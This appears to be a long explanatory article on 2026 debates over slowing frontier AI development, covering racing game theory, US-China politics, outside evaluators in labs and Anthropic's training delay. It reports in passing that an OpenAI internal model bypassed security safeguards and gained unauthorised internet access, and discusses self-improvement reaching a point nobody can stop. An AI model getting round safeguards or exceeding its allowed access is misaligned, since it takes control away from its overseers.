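Companies that care only about the prize are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival slows down (56 against 45) or races (30 against 14). So both race and get 30 each, when they could have had 45 each by slowing down. An agreement to slow down would need someone to punish cheating. Inspectors alone wouldn't help, because each company would break the agreement even if it knew that the other was keeping it.

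If a catastrophe lowers each company's payoff by another 100, slowing down becomes the better choice when the rival also slows down, with a payoff of 35 instead of 26. If the rival doesn't, slowing down is the worse choice, with a payoff of −16 instead of −10. With these numbers, a company should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. Inspectors could make a big difference by letting each company see what the other is doing. This may be why Amodei put evaluators first, and he calls them the key step for verifying any commitment.

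The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, without waiting for guarantees from competitors. Supporters call this policy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have replied to him.

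The answer also depends on how much one company reduces the risk by slowing down alone. In the table, doing so cuts the risk from 40 to 30 per cent. If it cut the risk only to 39 per cent, racing would be the better choice even with a loss of 200. So someone can believe that AI may well kill everyone and still refuse to stop alone, but only if they also believe that stopping would barely reduce the danger. That is easier to believe when there are many competitors, some of them in China.

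### Washington and Beijing

Trump ruled out a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and told reporters that “whoever wins AI, wins”, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. China's government did not welcome the idea either. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, answered that “fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition” would only disrupt global AI governance.

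Chinese officials had some reason to be suspicious. Amodei wants to seek an agreement with China while keeping the export controls on chips, which would help America stay ahead as both countries slowed down. He would say that the lead makes caution possible, but China has little reason to accept a treaty that keeps it behind.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more hopeful about domestic rules than international agreements, though it acknowledges that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. International efforts made a little progress in September, when the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

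On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord therefore let each company set its own pace, as Zuckerberg and Huang wanted, although Amodei says it also recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

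### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people suspected that AI companies were exaggerating the danger to help themselves. Alexander describes three versions of this charge, all of which he considers clearly false. One is that a product powerful enough to kill everyone must also be good at office work, so the warnings are advertising. Another is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular is that the warnings will frighten governments into writing rules that shut out everyone except a few large, well-connected companies.

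His best evidence is the dates of the statements. Besides the 2013 debate with Yudkowsky, there is a July 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an ordinary employee of OpenAI, described a safety team of himself and Paul Christiano. He said he hoped to persuade other organisations to cooperate to avoid an arms race. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, ten months before OpenAI launched and years before it had anything to sell. Altman's case is the least clear of the three, because within a few months he was using the danger to persuade Musk to fund a new laboratory.

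Some people with no AI product to sell are also worried. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. Bengio, a university professor, also began campaigning that year. Alexander says that neither of them was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only after he resigned. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, runs an AI company and isn't worried. So a commercial interest in AI doesn't reliably predict alarm, and the survey of mostly academic researchers that Alexander cites supports this.

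Coxon insisted that the warnings were “not a marketing stunt”. He said executives tend to tone down their fears for the press, and that he had heard the same people sound more afraid in private. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving, which he did ten weeks before they began trading.

All this shows that the fear is sincere, but a sincere person can still favour rules that suit his company. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), so it would bind Anthropic and spare most start-ups. It could also protect Anthropic's position, because Anthropic is likely to remain among the leaders if everyone slows down while it is one of them. Export controls on chips are meant to hold back foreign competitors. The charge about shutting out rivals is therefore partly right about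 the likely effect, though the dates are evidence against that being the motive.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, when the company announced that it was delaying its next model. The rise seemed to fit the cynics' view, but investors may have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and one day's trading can't show why Amodei wrote his essay.

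Andrew Sharp, a technology commentator, has a better objection. He thinks the leaders mean what they say and are wrong. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) recalls that Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019. OpenAI published the full model nine months later, and little harm followed. Sharp thinks people in the AI industry share a narrow social world, treat every odd result as proof of their fears, and ignore what humans can do in response. For example, banks keep backups that aren't connected to any network, and launching a nuclear weapon requires several people.

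GPT-2 is a fair example of a false alarm, but it could only write text, whereas the agents of 2026 had broken into real companies. Sharp calls the fears vague and unfalsifiable. That is true of some of them, but Amodei's warning about a botnet can be tested, because he will have been wrong if the best agents are still nowhere near that ability in September 2027.

### What had changed by December 2026

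The clearest change was that outsiders now worked inside the labs. Huamani describes evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR this kind of access. According to its announcement, the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. OpenAI's staff may be wary of talking to these organisations after the company's dismissals in October.

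Anthropic was calling for slower progress, but METR had already estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR, which reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, attributed the speedup largely to help from AI.

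Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, the Associated Press reported, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they supply, but each company may decide on its own to slow down, so the subscribers have to show that there was an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about such an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

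Two labs slowed down, each by its own decision. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). It also postponed the launch of Astra to strengthen its safeguards. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. The company paused general releases and moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

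Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real commercial risk, but it changes the pace of development only slightly. Even if it stopped all progress at Anthropic for six weeks, which it doesn't, the company working at double its old speed would still advance about 1.8 times as far in the year as it had the year before.

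Anthropic is also trying out a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it, the rule would delay that point by 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. On Häggström's assumption, that would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei thinks could make a large difference. But Anthropic hasn't adopted the longer wait voluntarily.

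Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day as Amodei's, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Brockman was also one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, the accelerationists' political network. Meta had not announced a comparable delay. Anthropic says it will extend its own delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.
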